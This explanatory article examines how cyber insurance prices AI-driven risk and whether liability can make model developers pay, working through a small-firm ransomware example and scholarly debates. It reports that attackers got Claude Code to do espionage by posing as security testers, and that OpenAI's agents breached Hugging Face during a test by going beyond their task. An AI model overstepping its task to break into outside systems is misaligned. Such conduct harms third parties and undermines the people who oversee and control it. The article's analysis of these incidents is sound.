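# Can insurance price AI-driven cyber risk and make model developers bear its cost?

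## How cyber insurance works and how AI reaches the insured firm

Cyber insurance pays a business for losses that follow an attack on its computers, a theft of its data or a failure of its systems. A firm can buy it as a separate policy or as an add-on to its general business cover. It first became common in North America, where early laws on data breaches raised the cost of losing people's records and ordinary business insurers stopped covering that cost.

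AI has changed the risk that cyber insurers cover. Models that write software can also find flaws in it. In *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) judge that the newest models do this faster and on a larger scale than human teams, but that it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Small firms have the most at stake, since they account for most of the incidents and claims in Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026). One dispute is whether insurers can price the added loss and keep covering it when a single attack hits thousands of customers. The other is whether lawsuits could make model developers, the companies that train and release the models, pay for the harm their models add.

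The cyber insurance market is small relative to the risk. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), put worldwide premiums (what customers pay for cover) at $15.3 billion for 2024. Its *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) gives nearly $15 billion for 2025 and forecasts about $28 billion by 2030. Recamara's *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* cites an earlier Munich Re forecast of more than $30 billion for 2030. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* has the newest figures, projecting $16.4 billion for 2026 and $17.1 billion for 2027. The two reinsurers make their estimates separately, so the difference between them does not measure growth. United States premiums rose from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion in 2025, mostly because one insurer moved existing business from an offshore company to an American one, according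 to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026).

Most small firms have no cyber insurance. Swiss Re estimates that 5–10% of the smallest businesses and 10–20% of other small and medium-sized ones buy it, against 60–70% of large corporations. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that about 99% of the world's cyber losses are uninsured. That share is rough because estimates of total losses range from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year.

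### A ransomware attack on one small firm

A hypothetical wholesaler of machine parts has forty employees and $12 million in yearly sales. It pays a premium of $7,000 a year. The insurer promises to pay up to $1 million (the limit), and the wholesaler bears the first $25,000 of any loss (the retention, often called the deductible).

One weekend criminals get into the network, copy the personnel files and customer records, and encrypt the servers so that nobody can open an order. They demand $400,000 to unlock the machines and keep the files off the internet. Ransomware attacks now usually combine data theft with encryption. Coalition (2026), an insurer with more than 100,000 customers, found that 70% of its ransomware claims for 2025 involved both, and that attacks with data theft cost more than twice as much as those without.

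The wholesaler's own losses, which insurers call first-party losses, are the cost of restoring its operations, the income it loses in the meantime, and any ransom it pays. In this example, its backups are good enough that it can refuse the ransom. Its third-party losses are what it owes others after former employees sue over their stolen records and a regulator opens an inquiry. A standard cyber policy covers both kinds.

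| Cost of the attack | Amount | Part of the policy that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, lawyers, letters to people affected, credit monitoring | $90,000 | Incident response |
| Rebuilding servers and data | $60,000 | Data restoration |
| Eleven days of lost income, at $10,000 a day | $110,000 | Business interruption |
| Ransom | $0 | Cyber extortion |
| Lawsuits and the regulator's inquiry | $75,000 | Privacy liability and regulatory defence |
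| **Covered loss** | **$335,000** | |
| Retention | −$25,000 | The wholesaler pays |
| **Insurer's payment** | **$310,000** | |
| Customers who never come back | $60,000 | None |

The wholesaler pays $85,000 itself, and the insurer pays 78% of the total cost. The split is similar in real claims. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025), which draws on more than 10,000 claims from 2020 to 2024, found that insurers paid 69% of what incidents cost small and medium-sized firms, down from 81% in the previous edition.

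The wholesaler's loss of $335,000, or 2.8% of its sales, is large but not extreme. For American firms with less than $25 million in revenue, Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) found a median loss of about $38,000 across all kinds of cyber claim. One claim in ten cost around 3% of the firm's revenue or more, and one in forty cost over 7%. Averages for ransomware alone are much higher, at $269,000 for Coalition and $631,000 for NetDiligence. NetDiligence counts any company under $2 billion in revenue as small, and two attacks in 2022 that cost over $100 million each raise its average.

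If the wholesaler had paid the ransom, the insurer would probably have reimbursed it, though perhaps only up to a sublimit, which is a lower cap within the main limit. Coalition reports that 86% of the businesses attacked in 2025 refused to pay.

The limit matters most when a small firm holds a lot of other people's data. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes a small or mid-sized customer whose security software stopped most of the encryption, but the attackers still stole health information and Social Security numbers for more than four million people. Chubb reimbursed $4.7 million, including $2.4 million for notifying people and $1.2 million for monitoring their credit. Under the wholesaler's $1 million limit, the firm would have paid $3.7 million of that itself.

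Suppose the insurer covers a thousand firms like the wholesaler and collects $7 million a year. If twenty of them claim and the average payment is $185,000, it pays out $3.7 million. Its loss ratio, claims as a share of premiums earned, is 53%. Insurers usually count money set aside for open claims as well as money already paid. These inputs are close to real ones. Chubb's American figures since 2020 range from about 1 to 2.5 claims a year per hundred small-firm policies, and NetDiligence's average payment is $183,000. The remaining 47% has to cover staff, brokers and the insurer's own insurance, as well as any profit.

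The rating agency AM Best put the actual US cyber loss ratio for 2025 at 53% too. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that the ratio had risen for a second year, while prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row. Insurers call a period when competition lowers premiums and loosens terms a soft market.

The calculation works because the twenty attacks are mostly independent. If criminals found a flaw in software that 300 of the thousand firms use, the insurer could owe $55.5 million against $7 million of income. Losses that hit many customers through one shared cause are correlated losses, and insurers call their build-up accumulation. To survive them, the insurer buys reinsurance, which means it pays part of its premiums to a company such as Munich Re or Swiss Re to take on part of the losses. Reinsurance spreads the risk but doesn't remove it,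 because the reinsurer also covers other insurers whose customers run the same software.

Cover can also make the wholesaler less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Because the insurer now bears most of the cost of a bad backup, the firm has less reason to pay for a good one. The standard remedy is the retention, which leaves the customer with something to lose, but here it comes to $25,000 out of $335,000. Currat and colleagues also mention that insurance could encourage firms to pay ransoms, though Coalition's refusal rate suggests this effect is minor, at least recently. There is also evidence that insurance can make firms more careful. Pain and Romanosky (2026), writing for the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, cite a survey in which 76% of companies had raised their security spending in order to apply for cover.

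The wholesaler also knows things the insurer does not, such as whether anyone has ever tested the backups. Suppose two firms face the same $7,000 price and one is three times as likely to claim. The riskier firm gets a bargain and buys more cover, while the careful firm may go without. That leaves the insurer with riskier customers, so it has reason to raise the price, which drives out more careful firms. This is called adverse selection. Insurers try to limit it by examining applicants and charging according to what they find, but Pain and Romanosky conclude that insurers still struggle to distinguish precisely between customers' risks.

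Once it has paid the $310,000, the insurer may try to recover the money through subrogation, its right to take over the wholesaler's legal claims and sue whoever caused the loss. Its case is no stronger than the wholesaler's would have been. The criminals are usually out of reach, so the realistic targets are companies, such as a contractor that left a server unpatched or the maker of faulty software. If an AI model played a part, its developer is another possible target, and the strength of the case depends on how the model contributed to the loss.

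### Three routes from a model to the loss

Criminals or government hackers may use a model that somebody else built, either by renting a commercial one through an account or by downloading an open one and running it on their own machines. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in detail a campaign that used a commercial model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets, passed the work off as legitimate security testing and approved the main steps. The model did 80 to 90% of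 the hands-on work. The operators had to check its results, which included passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified victims and authorities.

This was espionage against mostly large targets, so an insurer of small wholesalers can learn little from it about next year's claims. The kind of help the attackers got is still relevant to smaller firms. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools and used the model for labour and speed. Anthropic expects less skilled and less well-funded groups to be able to do the same. This forecast comes from the company that sells the model, and no one else could see the records of its use.

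When attackers use a model in this way, the insurer faces more of the crimes it already covers. Munich Re expects that in the near term AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, will increase the number of attacks more than their size. If so, past claims are still a usable guide to future losses, though a lagging one. In the example, an increase from twenty claims to thirty would raise the loss ratio from 53% to 79%, and the insurer could raise its price at the next renewal.

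Assigning blame to a developer is harder. A developer can fairly be blamed only for offensive uplift, the harm that attackers do with a model beyond what they could have done without it. That uplift may be mostly saved time for a state agency with trained staff, but it could be nearly the whole attack for a lone criminal. A court may also hold that the attacker's crime breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the victim's loss. The developer of a commercial model can cut off a user and has account records, so a victim at least has evidence to request. Once somebody has downloaded an open model, its developer has no account records for that user and cannot cut them off.

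A developer's own agent can also break into another company's systems with no criminal involved. This may happen when the developer is testing the agent or using it for its own work and the agent goes beyond its task, as in the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim can then identify the defendant, which is probably solvent and holds the logs. No third party's crime breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the loss, though the victim would still have to prove carelessness or some other legal ground. These losses are harder to price than those from criminal attacks, because insurers have almost no history of them and their number depends on how a few laboratories run their agents, which an insurer cannot learn by inspecting the firm it insures.

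AI can cause a loss even when the attacker doesn't use it. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the maker has to write a fix and every user has to install it. If word gets out early, as it did in October 2026 with two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, criminals learn of the flaw before most firms have fixed it. Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026) reports that the median time to fix a critical flaw completely was 43 days, almost two weeks longer than the year before, and that 31% of breaches resulted from an exploited flaw. Those figures cover all flaws, not only those found by AI.

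Losses of this sort hit every customer with the same software at once, so an average of past claims is a poor guide to them and the insurer has to consider accumulation. However, a flaw that firms have fixed can no longer hurt them, so AI-led searching might lower claims over some years. A developer that found a flaw and reported it privately has done what security researchers ask of everyone. The software's maker, or a firm that put off the update for two months, seems a likelier defendant unless the developer was careless with what it knew.

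The wholesaler may never learn which of these things happened to it. It may have only locked servers and a ransom note, or signs of an intruder. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that it can be hard to prove whether AI had any part in an attack or in writing the malware. The insurer usually pays the claim without knowing, so its records mix losses that a model made possible with losses that would have happened anyway.

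## Four views of what insurance and liability can do

An insurer can try to reduce losses as well as pay for them. The wholesaler's insurer might charge less to firms that test their backups, or turn away firms that don't. Model developers can buy liability insurance, which pays what they owe to people they have harmed, and their insurer might press them to keep their agents under better control. Scholars use the term "regulation by insurance" for the claim that insurers reduce harm by pricing risk, inspecting customers and setting conditions for coverage.

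Lawyers and economists disagreed about what insurance and liability can do long before AI. Some think insurers can price a new risk and reduce it. Others expect insurers to spread losses without improving safety, leaving governments to write the rules. A third group thinks little will change until courts can make developers pay, while a fourth argues that broad liability would blame the wrong party or cost more than it saves.

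### Insurers can price risk and reduce it

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) made the case for insurers as regulators, which they later condensed in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They start with the information that regulation requires. Anyone who regulates behaviour has to find out what people do, decide what they ought to do, and reward or punish them accordingly. Government agencies often inspect only a small sample of an industry and don't pay their staff by results. Courts learn only what the two sides present. An insurer has to gather this kind of information anyway, because it loses money if it sets the wrong price.

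Competition gives the insurer a reason to act on what it learns. If it discovers a precaution that costs $1,000 and saves $3,000 in claims, it can require the precaution, cut the premium by $2,000 and take customers from its rivals. It also keeps the savings from any loss it prevents before the policy renews.

Insurers have many ways to do this. They use application forms, site visits and shared industry data to sort customers, and they advise customers on which precautions are worth the money. Car insurers often gave discounts of 20% for Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Lojack also deters theft of other people's cars. Owners buy too few on their own because they don't gain from that protection, but an insurer with many customers does. The wholesaler is in a similar position to a car owner. It knows whether it has tested its backups but probably can't say how much a test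 is worth, while an insurer with thousands of claims might be able to.

Ben-Shahar and Logue compare the resulting premium to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the cost an activity imposes on other people. A regulator usually has to decide whether every firm must install a safeguard, whereas an insurer can charge more to firms that go without it and let each firm choose.

Ben-Shahar and Logue's evidence is strongest for workplace accidents. They cite some evidence that workplaces became safer, mainly at larger firms, when insurers based premiums on each employer's claims record. But ransomware gangs, unlike workplace hazards, change their tactics in response to new defenses. Ben-Shahar and Logue don't claim that insurers always do better than governments, and they accept that an insurer's interests can differ from society's.

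In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance lowers harm only when insurers' efforts to reduce it outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would gain from a bigger market. Two research organisations, rather than the company, funded the study.

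In a hypothetical case that illustrates Trout's model, a developer tests powerful agents that, without precautions, would do an average of $10 million of harm a year to outside companies. Precautions reduce the harm, but each additional million dollars spent on them reduces it by less.

| Yearly spending on precautions | Expected harm to outsiders | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
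| $1 million | $6.0 million | $7.0 million |
| $2 million | $4.0 million | $6.0 million |
| $3 million | $3.2 million | $6.2 million |

Trout begins with an ideal world in which nobody has insurance, everyone knows the risks, and courts make the developer pay for all the harm it does. The developer then minimizes the combined cost of precautions and harm by spending $2 million on precautions, since a third million would prevent only $800,000 of harm. Economists call this the efficient level of care.

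Real firms depart from that level because of what Trout calls distortions. Suppose overconfident managers believe their agents are 40% as dangerous as they are. If they spend $1 million, they expect to pay $2.4 million for harm, a total of $3.4 million. If they spend $2 million, they expect a total of $3.6 million. They therefore spend $1 million, and the actual expected harm is $6 million.

If the developer buys insurance at a premium that doesn't depend on its behavior, precautions no longer save it any money. It stops spending on them, and the harm rises to $10 million. This is moral hazard, which Trout expects to be greater when the policy's limit is higher.

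An insurer that knows the true risk can counter this by charging a premium equal to the expected harm at each level of precaution. The developer then bears the full cost of each option and spends $2 million on precaution. The harm falls to $4 million, compared with $6 million without insurance, and Trout calls this improvement a net regulatory effect. If the insurer had only reduced the harm from $10 million to $7 million, it would have undone most of the increase caused by its own policy but still left outsiders worse off than with no insurance.

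Insurance can therefore reduce harm only where something was already wrong, such as managers underestimating the risk. Managers who judged it correctly would have spent the $2 million on precautions anyway. But overconfident managers will think the policy is a bad deal, because they expect going uninsured to cost $3.4 million, while the policy and precautions together cost $6 million. Trout therefore doubts that a voluntary market will be enough and favours a carefully designed insurance mandate.

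Trout's later article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), lists the distortions at the leading AI companies. They are in a race whose winner may take most of the market. Each pays for its own safety research while its rivals share the benefit, and an accident at one would damage the reputation of all. None could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe. Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters, and the company most willing to race ahead probably underestimates the danger most. An insurer that covered several developers would gain from research that none of them wants to fund alone, much as car insurers gain from Lojack.

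Trout expects insurance to have the most effect when the victims are not the firm's customers. Customers can refuse a dangerous product, which gives its maker a reason to be careful even without courts or insurers. The wholesaler cannot exert that pressure, since it may never have bought anything from the developer. Trout limits the claim to accidents, because nobody can insure their own deliberate attacks. For cyber losses, insurance can therefore influence the firm that left a server unpatched or the developer whose agent escaped control, but not the criminal.

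Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a new and rare risk comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. Although they had very little data, the insurers turned out to be within the right order of magnitude, and the government did not. However, reactors are few and change little from year to year, and insurers could send engineers to inspect them.

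### Insurers will spread losses and leave safety as it was

In 2022, law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued against the claim that insurers reduce harm, which they named the "regulation thesis". They accept that insurers use retentions, inspections and conditions, but argue that insurance makes customers less careful and that most of what insurers do only offsets this. In the developer's case, bringing the harm from $10 million back to $6 million only undoes the increase that insurance caused, and Abraham and Schwarcz see large obstacles to getting it any lower.

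*The Dark Side of Insurance* makes a more suspicious version of the argument. It argues that a single insurer gains in the short run when its own customers have fewer losses, but insurers as a group need risk to have something to sell, so in the long run they have an interest in keeping it high. This is a claim about motive, and it would matter much only if competing insurers acted together.

The history of cyber insurance is better evidence. Schwarcz has since joined Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, to apply the sceptical case to AI. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) starts that history in California in 2002, when thieves took information about thousands of state employees from a state data centre. Partly in response, the legislature passed SB 1386, the first American law to make companies report breaches of personal information.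 People now learned when a company had lost their data, and they sued. Insurers began to sell cover for the legal bills, and cyber insurance grew out of those policies. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 on notifying people.

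In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to a roundtable in Washington and asked them what was slowing the growth of the cyber insurance market. Officials wanted the market to grow because they thought insurance would improve security. Homeowners install smoke detectors and sprinklers to get fire insurance, and the officials hoped companies would adopt good security for the same reason. Insurers could see from their claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts for them, and change their requirements every year at renewal, whereas a regulation could take many years to pass.

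The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers never developed a set of best practices and spread it through discounts. Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, which insurers had not expected. In a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums to keep up. In 2022, twenty years after California's law and ten years after the roundtable, President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

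Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to happen with AI. If lawmakers make developers and deployers (businesses that use a model) liable for more harm, those companies will buy insurance against it, and the pressure to be safe will then reach them mainly through insurers. To pass that pressure on, insurers would have to charge careful companies less, which they can't do without good data. Few laws require anyone to report harm from AI, even when the victim knows that a model was involved. The data that does exist will also go out of date quickly, because both the models and the attackers change.

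Insurers would also need to inspect AI systems closely, and most lack the staff. Brokers and clients want a quick process, so an insurer that demands a thorough inspection risks losing the customer to one that only asks for a completed form. Schwarcz and Wolff say that cyber insurance prices therefore depend mostly on a company's revenue and industry. An AI developer whose insurance was priced this way would, like the developer with the flat premium, have no reason to spend on precautions.

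After an attack, lawyers supplied by the insurer may also keep investigators from writing down what went wrong, in case a plaintiff obtains the record. This lowers the customer's legal bill, but nobody learns which safeguards failed. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that when insurers can't measure a risk, they help their customers limit liability instead. They want governments to require reports, audits and tests before harm occurs. They approve of California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards and caps penalties at $1 million, even for disasters that kill more than 50 people.

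They concede that liability and insurance may work well for visible, frequent accidents such as self-driving car crashes, and that regulators will also find it hard to decide which safeguards to require. The history therefore shows that insurers did badly without reporting rules, but not whether a regulator would have done better.

Trout replies that the history is out of date. Cyber insurers used to rely on yearly questionnaires, but some now scan their customers' systems continuously. They have also settled on a few required safeguards, including multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout adds that even a premium that ignores precautions does some good, because a company that does more risky work pays more and so has a reason to do less of it. This benefit is weaker than the one Ben-Shahar and Logue describe, since such a premium would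 slow careful companies as much as careless ones. Trout agrees with the sceptics about the lawyers and also wants rules that force companies to disclose incidents.

### Developers must be liable before insurance can help

In April 2025 Gabriel Weil, a law professor, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI commented on a draft report by a group advising California on the most advanced AI models. The group had suggested that encouraging insurance could make AI companies bear, or "internalize", the costs they impose on others. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) replied that insurance probably couldn't do this by itself. Companies buy liability insurance because they fear having to pay damages. If no court would make a company pay, it has no reason to buy insurance, and if a law requires it to, the premium will reflect what the insurer expects to pay rather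 than the harm.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's insurer knows the risk exactly, but victims recover only 20% of their losses because most can't prove their case. The insurer expects to pay $2 million a year if the developer takes no precautions and $1.2 million if the developer spends $1 million on them. The precautions would save only $800,000 in premium, so the developer doesn't take them, and outsiders' expected losses stay at the full $10 million a year. Better pricing can't fix this, because the premium already matches the claims the insurer expects to pay.

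Weil and Arnold prefer liability to detailed rules because nobody yet knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. A regulator has to choose precautions in advance and persuade enough people that they are worth the cost. Under liability, the company chooses them and pays damages only if harm follows. Courts also decide later, when they know more. Weil and Arnold compare liability to a price on carbon emissions. A government can measure emissions and tax them, but it can't measure a model's risk beforehand, so the company has to pay after the harm occurs.

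They think the case is strongest for harm to outsiders. A developer and its customer can agree in their contract who bears which loss. Software companies have long used this freedom to disclaim nearly all liability, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes, and most customers have no power to bargain over the terms. The wholesaler has no contract with the developer, so it had no chance to bargain. Weil and Arnold also oppose safe harbors, laws that protect companies from lawsuits in return for steps such as publishing reports. A protected company would have little reason to go beyond those steps.

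The argument depends on Weil and Arnold's expectation that people will generally be able to trace harm to a particular AI system and hold the company behind it to account. That seems right for an agent that escapes from a test, as in the Hugging Face breach, but doubtful for the wholesaler hit by ransomware, which may have only a ransom note as evidence.

Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced models. In an essay in Noema, he argues that the law should treat their development like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, where people can owe damages even if they were careful. By July 2026 he had added compulsory insurance to the proposal. In Weil (2026), *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, he answers the sceptics' objection about missing data by noting that insurers covered satellite launches before any satellite had a loss history. He argues that an insurer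 needs only a price at which it will provide cover, and that it can charge more for a system that is hard to evaluate. He doesn't expect this to work for extreme catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt in one has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration also took up liability, but for a different purpose. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, with government help to make safety standards binding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against giving the companies legal protection in return. *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) reports that on September 15 he told a House committee that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate". A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*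 (Pringle, 2026) quoted him as refusing the laboratories a "liability shield". Bessent also said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's agents had carried out during a test.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, thinks product liability should discipline AI companies and their models should not need government approval. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

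President Trump rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of control. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, his new AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that some legal experts doubted existing law was adequate. Courts have few precedents on who pays for what a runaway agent does, or on how careful a developer has to be. Congress was drafting bills by then, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

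Bessent and Sacks therefore share Weil and Arnold's belief in liability but not their doubts about current law. Weil and Arnold asked for clear liability rules, especially for harm to people who don't use the product, and listed gaps in current law among the reasons insurance might fail. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, also supports liability. But in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he objects to people who use it as an argument against regulation, and thinks it is pointless without rules that fit AI. His objection matters here because a developer gives up little by promising to rely on lawsuits if victims can't win them.

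### Broad liability blames the wrong party or costs too much

Many scholars of tort law, the law of compensation for harm, think victims will rarely be able to prove that a developer was careless, because nobody can see how a model reached its decision. They favour strict liability, under which companies that sell AI would pay for the harm whether or not anyone could show a mistake. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, thinks they have left out the cost of insurance. Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, leads the drafting of an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI. Courts often follow the institute's summaries of the law, so his view could matter more than most.

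Geistfeld argues that strict liability would make many people pay twice for the same cover. Many victims already have health or other insurance. Under strict liability, companies would buy liability insurance against the same injuries and recover the cost through higher prices. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might make companies safer, but argues that the people it is meant to protect would still lose if the extra safety was worth less to them than the extra cost.

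The thousand wholesalers in the earlier example expect $3.7 million of insured losses a year and pay $7 million for cover. Suppose developers were liable for all those losses, bought liability insurance with the same loss ratio, and added the $7 million premium to their prices. Insuring the same losses would then cost $14 million, and liability would have to halve the losses to bring the cost back to $7 million. If the wholesalers' insurers recovered everything they had paid through subrogation and cut their premiums to match, the total would be about $10.3 million, and the losses would have to fall by about a third.

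These conditions are demanding, but they assume that the victims have insurance. Most Americans have health insurance, but most small firms have no cyber insurance, so they have no cover to duplicate. A claim against a developer might be their only way to get any money back. Geistfeld's objection therefore applies best to AI-driven cyber losses at large companies.

Others doubt that insurers will cover such liability at all. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes insurers pulling back from AI risk in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, in which generative AI failed three of the nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable and had trouble meeting five more. The worst problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers run,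 what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already could not buy as much cover as they needed.

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that these worries will prove exaggerated. Existing liability policies already give some silent cover, meaning that they neither expressly cover nor exclude losses from AI. Sharkey and Abraham expect insurers to add policies that cover AI expressly, as happened with cyber insurance. They value the American cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion, which is closer to other estimates for the whole world. Abraham argued in 2022 that insurers seldom make their customers safer, but this is compatible with the prediction because an insurer can pay for a risk without reducing it.

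A simpler objection to suing developers is that a criminal caused the harm by choosing to break into the wholesaler's network. In court, the developer would argue that this intervening criminal act broke the chain of causation. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker, and developers can't always tell the two apart. The spies who used Claude Code, for example, posed as security testers. If every successful disguise led to a lawsuit, a developer might refuse to help real testers, and defenders would lose a tool that criminals could still get from an open model.

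The argument for placing all the blame on the criminal is good where the developer took reasonable care. It barely applies to a developer that ignored warnings about an account, and it doesn't apply to an agent that broke in with no criminal involved. Criminals also rarely pay, so blaming only them leaves the loss with the wholesaler or its insurer. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it remained unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

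### Where the views part

The dispute between Trout and the sceptics is largely about what happens when a small firm applies for cover. Insurance can make small firms safer if the insurer can tell whether the firm tests its backups, and charges or refuses it accordingly, but it can't do much if the price depends only on revenue and industry. Pricing also depends on whether past claims still predict future ones now that attackers use AI, and on whether premiums have kept up with any change.

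Even a good estimate of the average loss may not protect an insurer when one flaw hits thousands of its customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff treat such catastrophes as the hardest case. Trout does too, but also sees them as the greatest opportunity. An insurer neither spreads nor reduces losses involving AI if it excludes them, or if it doesn't mention them in the policy and disputes coverage later.

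The disagreement over developers is partly legal. Bessent and Sacks are right only if existing law lets a victim, or an insurer that has paid one, win against a developer. The victim or insurer would have to show which model caused the harm, show that the developer was careless or that the law doesn't require carelessness, and overcome the objection that a criminal intervened. For Weil and Arnold to be right, the threat of losing must also change what developers do. It might not if a developer can't pay the damages, or if it can pass the cost on to its insurer and carry on as before.

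If voluntary insurance and ordinary lawsuits are not enough, governments could require developers to buy insurance, let insurers or developers share the largest losses, or promise public money for losses above a set level. Weil and Trout both favour some compulsion, but its value depends on whether insurers can price the risks the law would make them cover.

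## How insurers underwrite a small firm

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a customer, on what terms and at what price. Currat and colleagues describe how underwriters of a complex company work closely with its staff, who know its systems best. The wholesaler's $7,000 premium is too small to cover that work, so the insurer relies on a form, some software and what it knows about similar firms.

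### From application to quote

The underwriter begins with the wholesaler's revenue and industry, which are easy to check. They give the base rate, which is the claims to expect from an average firm of that size and kind. At-Bay, an American insurer that also sells security services, draws on more than 100,000 policy years (one policy in force for one year) in its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026). It found that customers with $25 million to $100 million in revenue claimed about three times as often in 2025 as customers with less than $25 million. Their average claim was also larger, at $267,000 against $180,000, so overall they were about 4.6 times as expensive to insure. Education businesses claimed more than twice as often as professional firms, though differences in size may explain part of that gap.

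The wholesaler then answers a questionnaire about its security, which typically covers whether staff log in with multi-factor authentication, whether the firm keeps backups that an intruder on the network can't reach, and how quickly it installs security updates. Some questions are hard to answer even in good faith. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives the example of yearly spending on IT security, which many firms can't separate from the rest of their IT budget.

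The person who fills in the insurer's form may not know the answers. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Very few firms with 10 to 49 employees had an IT specialist looking after security, and the job most often fell to a general office manager. Among businesses of all sizes, 22% of respondents could not say whether their firm had cyber insurance, even though they were the people most responsible for its security. Their answers about offline backups are unlikely to be more reliable.

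Insurers can check some answers by scanning the firm from the internet, as an attacker would, to see which machines respond, what software they run and whether any of it has known flaws. In 2025, 87% of At-Bay's ransomware claims began with a remote access service, usually a VPN, which lets staff connect to the office network from elsewhere. The Akira gang caused more than 40% of the ransomware claims, and 86% of its attacks hit firms with equipment made by SonicWall. At-Bay infers that the gang chose its victims by their equipment. If so, a scan would have revealed much more about a firm's risk than its size or industry would.

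However, a scan doesn't show whether the backups work or whether an employee will believe a fake invoice. Of At-Bay's claims related to an attack, 52% began with an email. Another 14% began at one of the customer's suppliers or clients, which the insurer usually can't inspect.

The underwriter compares the results with a list of required controls. Currat and colleagues mention multi-factor login, reliable backups, oversight of suppliers, and endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches each computer for suspicious activity. If the wholesaler lacks one of these, the insurer may refuse to cover the firm, raise the retention, or set a low sublimit for ransomware. Many firms would struggle to pass. Among British businesses of all sizes, 47% used some form of two-factor login and 34% had a policy of installing security fixes within 14 days. Cloud backups were more common, at 74%,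 but an intruder with the right password can sometimes delete them.

The underwriter then sets the limit and the retention. A higher retention removes small claims and reduces the rest, while the limit only affects the few claims large enough to reach it.

Some insurers keep scanning after they sell the policy. At-Bay collects data throughout the policy year and again when a customer files a claim. The premium is normally fixed until renewal, so if a dangerous flaw appears mid-year, the insurer's main response is to warn the customer. Currat and colleagues think AI may force insurers to rely more on continuous checking, because attackers could find a way to exploit a new flaw within hours.

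AI may also change the questions on the form. CyberCube's *Rise of AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* (2026) recommends that underwriters look more closely at login security, how quickly customers fix security flaws, and what permissions they give their own AI agents. William Altman, who wrote the threat briefing for CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, argues that attackers now sometimes do their damage before anyone can detect them, so the ability to recover may affect the cost of an interruption more than the usual preventive controls do. This would make a tested backup more valuable for the wholesaler.

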